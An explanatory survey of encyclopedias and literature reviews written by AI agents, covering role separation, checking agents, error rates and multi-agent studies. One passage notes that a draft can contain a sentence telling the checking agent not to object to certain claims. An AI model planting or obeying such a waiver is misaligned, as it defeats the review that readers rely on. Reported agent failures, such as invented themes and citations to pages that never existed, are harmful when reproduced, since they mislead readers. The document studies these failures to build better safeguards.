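# Human and AI-agent editorial teams: division of roles, human review and accountability in reference works built by agents

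## What an agent-built reference work is

An agent-built reference work is an encyclopedia, wiki or literature synthesis written mainly by AI agents, regardless of who reviews it. In some projects, people choose the topics and read and approve every draft; in others, they can only report mistakes. Readers use these works as they would any encyclopedia, to look up a date or learn the basics of a subject. Most will not open the sources, so it matters how often the work is wrong and who is responsible for its errors.

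An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as search or file editing. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its task.

An AI agent writing an encyclopedia entry on a bridge searches for sources, opens them, takes notes, drafts the entry and saves it to a file. It may go back to a source when two dates disagree. A chatbot asked when the bridge opened writes a reply for one reader. It may give the next person a different reply, and nobody keeps either one on a public page. The distinction isn't sharp, because many chatbots now search before they answer. But the entry is a lasting text that every reader sees in the same form, so an error in it misleads everyone who looks it up, rather than one person, until somebody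 corrects it.

### The older bots

Automatic article-writing long predates language models. In October 2002 a Wikipedia contributor called Ram-Man ran a program, rambot, that put figures from US census tables into a simple template giving each town's name, location and population. Wikipedia's history of Wikipedia bots dates the run to 18–26 October and puts its output at roughly 30,000 articles, thousands a day. English Wikipedia had only 50,000 articles at the time, according to reframetech's *My Colleague the Robot* (2017). The new articles made the public log of recent edits hard to use, and volunteers wanted to stop bots altogether for a while. They settled on a bot policy instead, and a Bot Approvals Group now decides which programs may run.

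Lsjbot, which Sverker Johansson built for the Swedish Wikipedia, did the same for species, rivers and mountains. By 2013 it had created about 454,000 Swedish articles, close to half of that edition. By January 2019 it had created 9.5 million articles in total, two-thirds of them in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. Johansson explained that it no longer creates articles in Swedish because opinion among the volunteers turned against it.

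In both programs, the programmer fixed every sentence in advance and the data filled the gaps, without a language model. Anyone who had seen the template and the table could have predicted the article. Reeves and Simperl (2025), in *Machines in the Margins*, a review of research on automatic writing for Wikipedia, credit this approach with firm control over structure and facts. But the templates take labour to write. One team in their review wrote template sentences for Hindi pages about scientists, and anyone who wanted the same pages in another language would have to write new templates.

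An agent can write about a court case or a school of painting without a template or a table of data, choosing its own sources and wording. Because of this freedom, any sentence it writes can contain an error unique to that sentence, whereas a template bot's errors come from its data or its template.

### Who writes and who decides

Projects differ most usefully by two things: who writes the text, and who decides that it may stand.

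In the most conservative arrangement, people write and software assists. Under World History Encyclopedia's *AI Policy*, editors reject submissions they suspect of being AI-written, though contributors may use AI to check grammar and spelling. The encyclopedia itself uses AI to assign date ranges to its more than 20,000 published items and to translate foreign-language versions back into English so that editors can compare them with the original.

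Agents can also write text for people to approve. Such a project has an approval gate, a point that a text cannot pass until a named person or agent accepts it. Reeves and Simperl describe an early case from Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and colleagues, in which a model generated short summaries from structured data for topics that lacked an article, and Wikipedia editors chose whether to reuse the text in their own articles. The model was an older kind of neural network and hardly an agent, but the division of labour is the same.

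In a third arrangement, people can only suggest changes. Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that the AI company xAI launched in October 2025, works this way. Readers submit corrections, and according to AIgazine's *Grokipedia v0.2 Hits 500,000 Edits*, the system that generates the articles also reviews and applies them. *The case for an online encyclopedia managed by AI agents*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would also hand moderation to models, giving the most authority to those that had proved most reliable. A non-profit would choose the models.

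Finally, one owner may direct agents that maintain a public or private wiki. Hargadon (2026) runs a public encyclopedia about AI and the arguments around it. Google's Gemini model writes the articles from a structured scope that he sets for each topic. Every article opens with a disclaimer about its authorship, and he offers the articles as an orientation, "not a citable authority". Longterm Wiki, which covers the long-run future and AI, is a similar project with one owner. In a private wiki, the owner adds a new source to a folder, and the agent writes a summary page and updates the index.

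The practical difference between these arrangements is what happens to a draft that nobody has read. It stays unpublished if a person must approve it first, but it is already public if people can only suggest corrections. If the work has a single owner, the outcome depends on that person's habits, which readers usually have no way of knowing.

### Supported, true, complete

Evaluators usually measure the quality of an agent-built reference work by counting claims, which are statements that can each be checked on their own. The sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries two railway lines" contains two claims, and the first may be right even if the second is wrong.

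A claim can be supported by its cited source and still be false. An error in rambot's data, for example, corrupted around 2,000 of the new articles. A checker who compared those articles with the table would have passed every one, because the text faithfully repeated the table's error. To find such an error, a checker needs a second source.

It is just as possible for a claim to be true but unsupported by its citation. Suppose an agent produces the correct opening year of a bridge from what it learned in training, but cites a page that never mentions the year. A reader who only wants the year still gets the right answer, but one who tries to verify it won't find it on the cited page and has no way to tell whether the agent invented it.

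A claim that matches its source can also become false over time. In 2008 a bot named ClueBot II turned a NASA database into some 15,000 short articles on asteroids. One account in Wikipedia's history of Wikipedia bots says the articles became an out-of-date and broken copy of the NASA website. Editors undid the work in 2012, and one list of minor planets now replaces the articles.

An omission is something that an article on the topic should contain but does not. An entry on a medicine might make forty true, well-sourced claims about its benefits and leave out the side effects, and its error rate per claim would still be zero. If an operator rewards an agent for a low error rate, the agent can improve its score by dropping whatever is difficult or disputed, so the measure can lead to more omissions.

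A serious assessment scores coverage separately. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026), which tests agents against expert-level Wikipedia articles, uses Wikipedia's own criteria and treats breadth as its own category. An article must address the main aspects of its topic and cover all notable, referenced material within its scope, at least in summary, without needless detail. Omissions are harder to check than claims on the page, because noticing one requires knowing the subject or having a better article for comparison.

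### From claim errors to page errors

A small error rate per claim can still mean that most pages contain a mistake. Let e be the probability that a single claim is wrong and n the number of claims on a page. Each claim is right with probability 1 − e. If the errors are independent, meaning that one wrong claim makes the next neither more nor less likely to be wrong, the probabilities multiply:

P(page free of error) = (1 − e)^n

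An encyclopedia can have 99% of its claims right and still have errors in most of its long articles. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, only about 22% of articles with 150 claims will be free of error (0.99^150 ≈ 0.22), and such articles will contain 1.5 wrong claims on average.

The share of error-free pages for a few other values (these are illustrations, and no project's measured rates):

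| Claim error rate | 20 claims | 150 claims | 500 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.05% | practically none |
| 1% | 82% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 86% | 61% |

At the same error rate per claim, a long article is more likely than a short one to contain at least one error. Comparing two encyclopedias by their share of error-free pages therefore means little unless the pages are of similar length. For half of its 150-claim pages to be error-free, a project would need an error rate of about 0.46% per claim; for nine in ten, it would need about 0.07%.

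"Wrong" in the formula can mean either false or unsupported, as long as the meaning stays the same throughout. The formula does not count omissions.

Real errors are seldom independent and tend to cluster on certain pages. Suppose nine pages in ten have a claim error rate of 0.2%, while the tenth has a rate of 8.2%, perhaps because the agent misread its main source. The average is still 1%, but about 67% of pages are now free of errors, compared with 22% when every page had the same 1% rate. The bad pages have about twelve errors each. In general, when some pages are worse than others, applying the formula to the average rate underestimates the number of clean pages and hides how bad the worst ones are. Readers of an encyclopedia with clustered errors will find more pages fully correct but will occasionally be badly misled. Editors with limited time can repair it more easily, provided they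 have some way to find the bad pages.

A single cause can also produce errors on many pages. The rambot fault affected roughly one article in fifteen. reframetech reports that the defective articles made still more work for the human authors, a consequence of letting a program publish faster than anyone reads. With agents, the cause might be an unreliable website that dozens of entries cite, or one careless line in the instructions. Once someone finds the cause, the same correction may work for all the pages.

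### What researchers had built, and how they tested it

Twenty years of research on automatic encyclopedia writing produced few good figures on error rates. Reeves and Simperl searched five databases and got 4,909 hits, of which 2,876 were duplicates. They excluded work from before 2014, work without peer review, and papers that proposed a method without building and evaluating it, which left 51 papers.

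More than half of those generated the text of article sections. Others each handled one component: opening summaries, section headings, links, or the infobox (the panel of key facts beside an article). No system produced every part of an article. Even those described as producing full articles generated only headings, text and links, plus an image in one case. Only one study focused mainly on references. Its tool suggested medical reviews from the Cochrane Library for updating Wikipedia's health articles. This gap matters because without references, readers have no cited sources to check the text against.

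The choice of sources was also weak. The most common source was Wikipedia itself, which Wikipedia does not accept as evidence for its own articles. This does no harm in a summary or a list of links, but some systems composed supposedly new text from existing articles. Reeves and Simperl point out that as a model adds more such text, later output becomes more likely to draw on it. Systems that searched the web often made no particular effort to check whether a page was fit to cite, and some worked from as few as 20 search results.

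Of the 51 studies, 44 tested the generated text with computed scores, and some studies used more than one method. Typical scores were BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and word sequences the text shares with a reference text. These scores are poor at detecting errors, since changing 1932 to 1923 in a paragraph barely affects the overlap. In ten studies, the text was evaluated by people who were not Wikipedia editors, often crowdworkers or students. One team had its reviewers correct each output until it was fit for Wikipedia and recorded how much they had to change. This is closer to what an operator wants to know, though the corrections seem to have concerned style and language more than Wikipedia's content policies.

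Four studies had experienced editors evaluate the output. In one of them, which suggested section headings, crowdworkers judged the language, while editors also considered whether the article should have such a section at all. Seven studies published the text on Wikipedia and observed what happened to it. This is the most realistic of the tests, but it is uncontrolled. Editors removed some texts for copying protected material, other texts might attract no edits, and there was no settled method for interpreting the edits. A paragraph that survives for a year may be sound, or it may be that no one has looked at it.

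Reeves and Simperl acknowledge that their review does not cover tools built on today's large language models, so its counts cannot show how accurate an agent-built encyclopedia is now. They also found that every study had tested its method in isolation. They argue that a complete article would take several automated agents working together, and they leave to future work how people should manage and audit what the agents pass to one another.

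## How the work is divided among agents

An operator can give the research, drafting, fact-checking and editing of an encyclopedia article to one agent or divide them among several. Teams usually have a drafting agent, which writes text from sources, and a checking agent, which compares the draft's claims with those sources and reports any that they don't support. Some add a critic agent, which judges the draft's argument, completeness and clarity, but not its fidelity to the sources. Role separation means giving drafting, checking and approval to different agents or people, so that none approves its own work. It costs more money because each extra agent has to read the draft and often the sources.

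### Why separate the roles

Writers don't notice their own vague sentences because they know what they meant. An agent that checks its draft in the same session has a similar problem, because its notes, early guesses and reasoning are still in its context. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes a team of agents for complex work, argues that a checker with this full history is easily anchored by the writer's assumptions. A fresh session removes the history, but the paper argues that this isn't enough, because a checker that solves the whole problem again may add a second set of mistakes. The system therefore gives the checker one claim, the evidence for that claim and the requirement the claim has to meet.

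Even a short hint can bias a checker. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), on agents that act as judges, describes how a judge with a prior opinion may stop searching once it finds weak confirmation, or reinterpret evidence that points the other way. The paper suggests that a hint has less effect when a narrow test settles the matter, such as whether a program runs, and more when the evidence is scattered across files and web pages, as it usually is for an encyclopedia. This is an interpretation of differences between the paper's datasets, and the causes were not measured separately. Still, it is a reason not to show the checker the writer's confidence or any earlier verdict.

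The other reason to separate the roles is that someone who has studied the sources fills gaps in a draft without noticing them. If an entry on a bridge mentions "the second collapse" but never the first, a person who has read the engineering report will follow it easily, but a newcomer will be confused. The agent that checks the draft against the sources therefore can't also test whether a newcomer would understand it, because that test needs an agent that hasn't seen the sources.

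The agents are often the same model running in separate sessions, with different instructions and documents. Each session starts with a fresh view of the draft, but they may all miss the same errors (discussed in a later section).

### The Perseverance Composition Engine

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system that applies this reasoning in unusual detail. William Waites, of the University of Southampton, built the Perseverance Composition Engine to write documents from a collection of sources. It mostly produces scholarly prose, but as with an encyclopedia, the central difficulty is keeping the text within what the sources support. He modelled the system on human institutions, which use auditors and blind peer review because they do not expect every individual to be reliable.

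The engine has seven agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models.

| Agent | Job | What it can open |
|---|---|---|
| Concierge | Turns the user's request into a specification | All documents |
| Commutator | Routes the project to the right agent | Specifications and the document catalogue |
| Curator | Sorts, summarises and labels documents | The full document database |
| Composer | Writes and revises the draft | Sources, specification and all earlier feedback |
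| Corroborator | Checks claims against the sources | Sources, draft and specification |
| Critic | Judges the draft without the sources | Draft and specification |
| Compressor | Shortens long message histories | Message histories |

A project starts with the Concierge, the only agent that may ask the user a question. The other agents must work from the specification they have. The Commutator sends the project to the Curator if the documents need sorting, and otherwise to the Composer. The Composer hands over only a draft, without explaining how or why it wrote it that way.

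The Corroborator judges each draft either "substantiated" or "fabricated". A single unsupported claim makes a draft "fabricated", and the Corroborator's instructions rule out facts that are only "mostly verified". "Fabricated" is a strong word, since it covers both an invented study and a reasonable inference that goes slightly further than its source. A draft with that verdict goes back to the Composer with an explanation of which claims lack evidence, and the Critic does not score it.

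A substantiated draft goes to the Critic, which scores its chances of acceptance at a reputable peer-reviewed journal from 0 to 100. The engine approves drafts that score at least 85 and returns the rest to the Composer, which keeps the comments from every earlier round. Waites calls this threshold a pragmatic choice, high enough to stop weak drafts and low enough to reach in a reasonable number of rounds. Each reviewer can write up to 1,000 words of comments. When the message history fills 75% of the model's context window, the Compressor replaces it with a summary.

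### Restriction by software

The Critic cannot open a source, whatever the wording of its instructions, the draft or a user's message. Every document in the engine has a visibility label, and source material is labelled "candidate". Agents find documents only through listing functions, small programs that each return the documents with one label. The Composer and the Corroborator have the function for candidate documents, but the Critic does not. This is called information restriction, in which software rather than an instruction limits which documents an agent can open. It is stricter than a human peer reviewer's promise not to look up the author, which the reviewer can break.

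*FS-Researcher* (2026) applies the same idea to the writer. One agent searches the web and builds a knowledge base of files. A second agent, which has no web tools, then writes the report with those files as its only source of facts. Anyone who checks the report should therefore be able to trace each claim to a saved file. But the second agent also reviews its own sections against a checklist and marks them complete, so the design restricts the writer's information without separating approval from writing.

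The restriction on the Critic is incomplete. Waites lists among its tools a function for opening feedback documents, which include the Corroborator's reports on what the sources do and do not support. The Critic could also infer that another agent has already approved the facts, because only substantiated drafts reach it for a score and all the agents share a prompt that describes the team. Waites did not test whether this affects its scores.

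The software does not protect the Corroborator's verdict either, because the Corroborator reads the draft, and a draft can contain sentences addressed to it. *Artificial Organisations*, which the engine drafted, states in its appendix that the human author vouches for the technical details and that the Corroborator "need not object to these factual claims about implementation frameworks". Here a named person openly waived the check, but the same sentence could bypass it if an agent wrote it or copied it from a web page. An operator who wants exceptions would do better to record them where the drafting agent cannot write.

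### An impossible assignment

Waites follows one project through all five rounds. The Composer had to summarise a literature review, giving its main themes, key authors and conceptual frameworks. But the source was actually a transcript of a partly failed Google Scholar Labs search, with titles, authors' names and a few snippets of text.

In the first round, the Composer invented themes and frameworks, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. In the second, the Composer pointed out that the source did not fit the task and asked for clarification. The Corroborator had no finished text to check and again returned "fabricated", although the Composer had made nothing up this time. The third draft was a plain bibliography taken from the transcript. It passed the Corroborator, but the Critic gave it 28 because the task called for more than a list. In the fourth round, the Composer refused to make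 up themes and gave the user four alternatives, which the Critic scored at 85. In the fifth, the Composer turned the refusal into a document about preventing mismatches between source and task, which scored 92.

Together, the two reviewers ruled out both easy solutions, inventing entries and submitting a thin list. The result was good, because a reference work is better off with no entry than with an invented one. But it took longer than necessary. The Composer had found the problem by the second round, and a person could have answered its question in a minute. Because the engine allows only the Concierge to question the user, the Composer went through three more drafts.

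The scores are harder to explain, because they are meant to estimate a draft's chances at a journal, and a journal is unlikely to accept a refusal as a literature review. The Critic seems to have rewarded a sensible response to a bad assignment instead. Waites concedes that the engine had access to his theory of institutional design, so he cannot tell how much of the refusal came from the team's structure and how much from reading about such structures. He cites an earlier project in which an agent moved toward refusal without that material, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to draw a firm conclusion. Nobody gave the same task to a single agent, which might also have refused.

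### What the engine's figures can show

Waites reports on 474 projects, most of them small, such as drafting one section of a document. When he counted, 327 (69.0%) were complete, 86 had failed, 60 had been aborted by the user or system, and one was still running. The Corroborator examined 733 documents and judged 381 (52.0%) fabricated and 352 substantiated.

The 52% figure is how often one agent objected. No person or independent method checked its verdicts, so the number of false alarms and missed errors is unknown. Waites takes the nearly even split as a sign of real quality control. The split does rule out a checker that passes or rejects everything, but tossing a coin for each document would produce the same result. To estimate accuracy, people would have to repeat a random sample of the checks without seeing the Corroborator's answers.

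Better support comes from a series of rejections that Waites examined one by one. Six projects in a row failed while trying to describe the engine's own memory. One draft claimed that agents routinely use document labels to find earlier work, and the Corroborator replied that the evidence showed a single case, in which a user had told the agent to do so. Catching such a subtle overstatement is valuable. But Waites solved the problem by improving the documentation, without changing the software, so some of the rejected descriptions may have been true. The Corroborator compares a draft with a folder, and it cannot distinguish a true claim that the folder doesn't document from an invented one.

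A single bad claim fails a whole document, so the 52% would not be a claim error rate even if every verdict were right. Under the formula from the previous section, a claim error rate of 1.5% would leave about 47% of 50-claim documents with no bad claims. For ten-claim documents, a rate of about 7% would give a similar result. Successive drafts of the same text also count as separate documents.

Waites found checking verdicts for only 167 of the 474 projects. Of these, 47 had only passes, 26 had only rejections and 94 had both. At least 160 of the 327 completed projects therefore have no recorded verdict. Some of them were probably curation jobs with no draft to check, but a completed project has not necessarily been checked.

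In the 98 projects with full review cycles and scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 24.9 points between first and last draft (95% confidence interval 20.3 to 29.6), over an average of 4.3 rounds. The paper's abstract gives the gain as 79%, which is the average of these projects' relative gains. Low starting scores inflate that average, since a rise from 28 to 92 counts as a 229% gain.

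The Critic's score was used both to decide when to stop revising and to measure improvement. The Composer also revised in response to the Critic's comments, so the last score was almost bound to be higher than the first. Suppose a critic drew its scores at random between 40 and 100, and a project stopped at the first score of 85 or more. The project would take four rounds on average. Its first score would average 70 and its last 92.5, a gain of 22.5 points even if the writing didn't improve. The real Critic's scores were clearly not random, since it gave the bare bibliography a low score. But the stopping rule alone could produce about the same gain as the 24.9 points reported. Only outside readers comparing the first and last drafts could judge how much the writing had improved.

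A completed project cost $0.29 on average, against $0.20 for a failed one and $0.59 for an aborted one. Total spending was $149.22, or about $0.46 per completed project with the unsuccessful ones included. Waites considers $500 a more realistic total once planning and development are counted, or roughly $1.50 per completed project. Neither total includes his own time. Users wrote the specifications, supplied the sources, reviewed the output and decided when to give up, and for most operators that labour would cost far more than the models.

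Waites acknowledges most of these weaknesses. He describes the case studies as illustrations, notes that all the results come from one model family and one kind of work, and says he lacked the money for expert panels. He warns against extending the findings to a system that runs without supervision. He also proposes two comparisons that would test his idea directly. One would compare the team with a single agent that does all the jobs. The other would keep the team but only tell the Critic not to look at the sources, to test whether enforcing this in software makes a difference.

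### Editors, reviewers and sections

*LiRA* (Go, Ly and colleagues, 2025) divides a literature review by section as well as by role. An outline agent reads up to 50 of the references and plans the article. Writing agents then draft subsections of about 1,000 words in parallel, each using only the references that match its subsection. An editor agent smooths transitions and removes repetition throughout, but must not alter the facts. A reviewer agent judges outlines and sections for qualities such as completeness and clarity, and has the text regenerated if it falls short.

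LiRA's reviewer can only delay a text, which moves on after three rounds whether or not it meets the standard. In Waites's engine, a draft can fail permanently. The rule for LiRA's editor is also weaker than the restriction on Waites's Critic. It is simple to withhold a document from the Critic, but an editor must be able to rewrite any sentence, and a small change of wording can change a fact. Go and colleagues describe no software that enforces the editor's rule. Enforcing it would require comparing the claims before and after editing.

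Go and colleagues also ran the system without its editor and found that the editor's overall effect was small and negative, though it slightly improved coverage and relevance. In another test, they switched the reviewer from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, which the rest of the system used, to gemma3:4b, a small open model. The citation score rose from 0.76 to 0.77 on one dataset and stayed at 0.73 on the other. They interpret this as a sign that the system works with different models, but the scores would also barely change if the reviewer contributed little. Running the system without a reviewer would distinguish between these explanations.

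LiRA did well against other methods on 125 computer science reviews and 125 reviews from other fields. Its citation scores were 0.76 and 0.73, against 0.63 and 0.55 for AutoSurvey, an earlier multi-stage system, and 0.14 and 0.06 for a single prompt to the same model. The scores combine how many claims have supporting references with how many references are relevant. But gpt-4o-mini both wrote the reviews and judged whether references supported their claims, and it saw only the references' abstracts when judging. The single prompt is also a weak baseline, because it called the model once and LiRA called it many times. In a small human evaluation, three subject experts compared 30 snippets and preferred LiRA's to those from human-written reviews, and a second group rated 15 snippets from LiRA and AutoSurvey. Both groups judged coverage, structure and relevance but did not count factual errors.

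*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a system that divides editing as well as writing among agents. Research agents each investigate and write one section. A global editor then reads the assembled report, finds repetition and contradictions, and decides which section should deal with each. Local editors make those changes, each within its own section, so a passage can be fixed without regenerating the rest. The system scores well on public tests, but models did the grading, and the scores reflect an improved model as well as the use of multiple agents.

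### Teams against single agents at equal cost

A team of five agents makes at least five calls to a model. If it beats a single agent that answers once, the extra computation alone may explain the difference. A fair test gives the single agent the same amount of computation, either by letting it reason for longer or by having it answer several times and taking the most common answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies. Teams of agents had beaten a single pass by one agent in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those leads disappeared when the teams were compared with repeated answers produced without any communication. Across all 474 comparisons with repeated or resource-matched answers, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average, and they were not ahead in 74% of them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi acknowledges that the average doesn't represent the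 whole field, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five designs for a team of agents. They gave the single agent and each team the same total number of thinking tokens, the word fragments a model produces while reasoning before it answers. The questions had known answers and required linking several facts. One team had specialised roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct over the models and datasets tested, and the team of specialists averaged 38.1%. With 10,000, they were almost equal, at 42.6% for the single agent and 42.3% for the team.

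Their explanation comes from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that agents in a team write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary can lose a fact from the source, but it cannot add evidence that the source lacked. An ideal reader with all of C therefore does at least as well as one with only the messages.

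Real models do not read perfectly, so Tran and Kiela also tested them on text with words replaced at random. With 30% of the words replaced, the single agent was still ahead, but with 70% replaced, a team working in steps did clearly better. The single agent also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences, which is closer to what an agent finds in a messy source folder.

None of this settles whether an encyclopedia should have a separate checker. The Corroborator reads the same sources as the Composer, so it adds no information. Any benefit would have to come from using that information better, because its task is narrower and it didn't write the draft. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names three conditions under which communication between agents can raise accuracy: the agents hold different evidence, a verifier is much more likely to accept correct changes than wrong ones, or different models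 make different mistakes. Waites's engine runs on one model family, and its Critic has no information that the Composer lacks. Any gain in accuracy therefore depends mainly on how well the Corroborator verifies, which nobody measured.

Restricting information can also do harm. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five copies of a small model each held part of the evidence and had to choose among four candidates by debate. They chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One copy with all the evidence reached 92.5%. The agents all mentioned all of their private evidence in only 6% of cases. It therefore makes sense to hide sources from an agent that judges how clearly a text reads, but it is risky to divide them among agents that have to weigh them together.

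### When a reviewer can send work back

These tests all scored accuracy on tasks with right or wrong answers. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested report writing, using two teams that differed only in the manager's authority. Both teams had a researcher, analyst, writer, critic and manager, with the same models, tools and data. In one team the manager could reject work and order a revision, up to twice per report, while in the other the manager could only comment. Each team wrote a market report on each of 43 laptops, for 86 reports in total.

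The team whose manager could not reject work did slightly better. Its reports averaged 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.62 for the other team, and scored higher for clarity. Sending work back raised token use by 51.5%. The two teams' drafts were indistinguishable before revision, but afterwards the reports from the team whose manager could reject work contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could".

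The five models that wrote these reports also graded them. A model that gives brisk prose higher scores will mark down "may", although it is sometimes the accurate word in an encyclopedia. Both teams scored close to the maximum on the laptops' technical specifications, the only thing the researchers could check by script, so the experiment had little room to show a benefit to accuracy. It is good evidence against sending a text back for general improvement, but weak evidence about sending back a claim that a source contradicts.

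A piece of arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses it for agents that revise their answers in a debate, but it applies equally to claims in a draft. Let p be the share of claims that are right, r the probability that a revision repairs a wrong claim, and s the probability that it spoils a right one. One round changes the share of right claims by

(1 − p)r − ps

which is positive only while p is below r/(r + s). Suppose a revision repairs half of the wrong claims and spoils 1% of the right ones. The break-even point is then about 98%. A draft with 90% of its claims right improves, but one with 99% right gets worse. In an article of 150 claims at that level, the revision would fix fewer than one error on average and introduce about one and a half.

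An operator should therefore limit what a revision may change more narrowly as the draft gets better. Apodex keeps s small by returning only the disputed claims, and confining an editor to one section has the same effect. The LongCat team cites evidence that agents revising a report can satisfy new comments while damaging its earlier coverage or citations. In Waites's engine, the Corroborator is meant to re-examine each new draft, which gives some protection, but only against errors it detects.

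Few human judgements compare single agents with teams. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), six practitioners rated four reports on failed software tests, two from a single agent and two from a team. The median usefulness rating was 1.5 points higher for the single agent's report in one scenario and 2 points higher for the team's in the other. With so few raters and reports, these differences could be due to chance.

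None of these studies gave a single agent and a team the same model, sources and budget and then had people count the unsupported claims in their finished articles. Waites's programme of comparisons would also cover other models and other kinds of work, and he estimates that it would need about two person-years plus computing costs.

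## Drafting from sources and the errors that enter

A checking agent works on what the drafting agent gives it, and some errors are much easier to catch than others. Anyone who opens the source can see that a date is wrong, but if the drafting agent never searched for a subject, there is nothing to check. It therefore helps to know at which stage of drafting an error entered.

Most drafting agents turn the topic into questions, search for answers, choose sources, plan an outline, write the sections and merge them. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes STORM, an early system from Stanford University that makes each of these steps explicit.

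### Questions, searches and sources

A model told only to ask questions about a topic tends to ask what, when and where. To get better questions, STORM looks up Wikipedia articles on related topics and uses their tables of contents to suggest five perspectives. For the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, one might be an event planner, who would ask about transport and the budget. A sixth perspective covers the basic facts. For each perspective, the model plays a Wikipedia writer who interviews an expert for up to five rounds. The model also plays the expert, but answers from web search results, so later questions can build on what the search found. STORM collected about 100 different sources per article this way, compared with 54 without the perspectives and 40 when it wrote all its questions in advance.

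The typical error at this step is omission. If no perspective leads to a question about the families who lost their homes to a new bridge, the entry will probably leave them out. An agent can also research the wrong thing. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) labels mistakes in agents' working logs, with one category for drifting from the goal and another for searching among the wrong candidates. An agent making the second mistake might include cable-stayed bridges in a list of suspension bridges.

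An agent can miss the one source that has the answer when it searches. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues tested this in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) with PaperQA2, an agent from the non-profit FutureHouse that answers questions from scientific papers. PaperQA2 can change its search terms after seeing the results and follow the references to and from a useful paper. A version that had to search, read and answer in a fixed order was significantly less accurate.

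PaperQA2 was tested on 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract. It got 66.0% of all the questions right, and 85.2% of those it answered. People who had a biology PhD or were working toward one scored 67.7% and 73.8% on the same measures, with about a week to work and any search tool they wanted. The agent found about as many answers as they did but gave fewer wrong ones, because it declined to answer about 22% of the questions. This is usually better for an encyclopedia, though it means more omissions.

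An agent may choose weak sources. STORM filters its search results with rules based on Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources, but promotional writing still got through. An article on the film *Gehraiyaan* described a festival as highlighting the power of stories. A Wikipedia editor who reviewed the article conceded that the source did say this, but thought it sounded like promotion. An agent may also find two sources that disagree. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that rely on an early or prominent source without checking further. If the top search result gives an old estimate of a bridge's cost, the agent may use that figure even though the final accounts are a few results further down.

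Using only scientific papers doesn't remove the problem. Skarlinski and colleagues also used PaperQA2 to compare the claims in 93 biology papers with the rest of the literature, and it reported an average of 2.34 contradicted claims per paper. Experts who saw its evidence and reasoning agreed with its judgment in 70 of the 100 cases they reviewed. In other evaluations, experts who saw the same passages without the reasoning agreed with the system on 60% of claims and with each other on 76%. The count is therefore rough, and a contradicted claim isn't necessarily wrong. Still, an agent that relies on a single paper will sometimes present a disputed finding as settled.

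### Outlining, writing and merging

STORM first drafts an outline from what the model learned in training, then revises it using the interviews. When Shao and colleagues removed the outline stage, the articles mentioned 7.4% of the people, places and other names in the corresponding Wikipedia articles, down from 14.1%. An outline can also include sections that the sources don't support. For example, if the outline for an article about a bridge that opened last year has a "Legacy" section, the agent will write something to fill it, even though the bridge doesn't have much of a legacy yet.

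Many factual errors enter when the agent writes the sections. Shao and colleagues had one author examine the unsupported sentences in ten of STORM's articles. The most common error was an inference that the sources didn't justify. The article on Lahaina, a town in Hawaii, said religion had always been the most important part of life there, but its source discussed religion in Hawaii and never mentioned Lahaina. Other errors were inaccurate paraphrases. One article said the Crimean Bridge was complete in June 2020, but its source gave that month for the first freight trains and said passenger trains had been running since the previous December.

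A citation can also end up on the wrong claim. An article on LK-99, a material that some researchers had claimed was a superconductor, cited a guide to the best graphics settings for the video game *Battlefield 2042*.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tested agents on investment research, found that 10–20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. One report gave February 2024 as the closing date of a British investigation of Amazon, but the government page it cited gave 3 November. Another correctly stated that the software company Synopsys was buying Ansys for $35 billion, but cited a page that seems never to have existed.

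An agent may also turn one favourable result into a general rule. One agent concluded in a report that generating images from tokens looked more promising than the approach used by the Stable Diffusion image models. It cited a paper in which people preferred the images from Emu3, a token-based model, but a table in the same paper showed Emu3 scoring lower than a Stable Diffusion model on a standard test. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, use this example to illustrate what they call smoothing, in which an agent draws a firmer or broader conclusion than its sources allow.

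Finally, merging can leave contradictions between sections. STORM writes its sections in parallel, joins them and asks the model to delete repetition. If the history section takes a bridge's opening year from a newspaper and the engineering section takes it from the builder's records, the article may give two different years. Deleting repetition won't fix this because the sentences aren't the same. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) lists failing to integrate information and piling up redundant content as separate faults, and an agent that removes redundancy well can still integrate information badly.

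### What Wikipedia editors made of STORM

Ten experienced Wikipedia editors compared STORM's articles on 20 topics with those of a simpler system, which searched once for the topic and then once for each section. Two editors judged each pair, and they preferred STORM's article in 26 of the 40 comparisons. The extra questions STORM asked made its articles broader and better organised. On a scale of 1 to 7, they averaged 4.00 for organisation, against 3.25 for the simpler system. Verifiability was about the same, at 3.80 for STORM and 3.85 for the simpler system.

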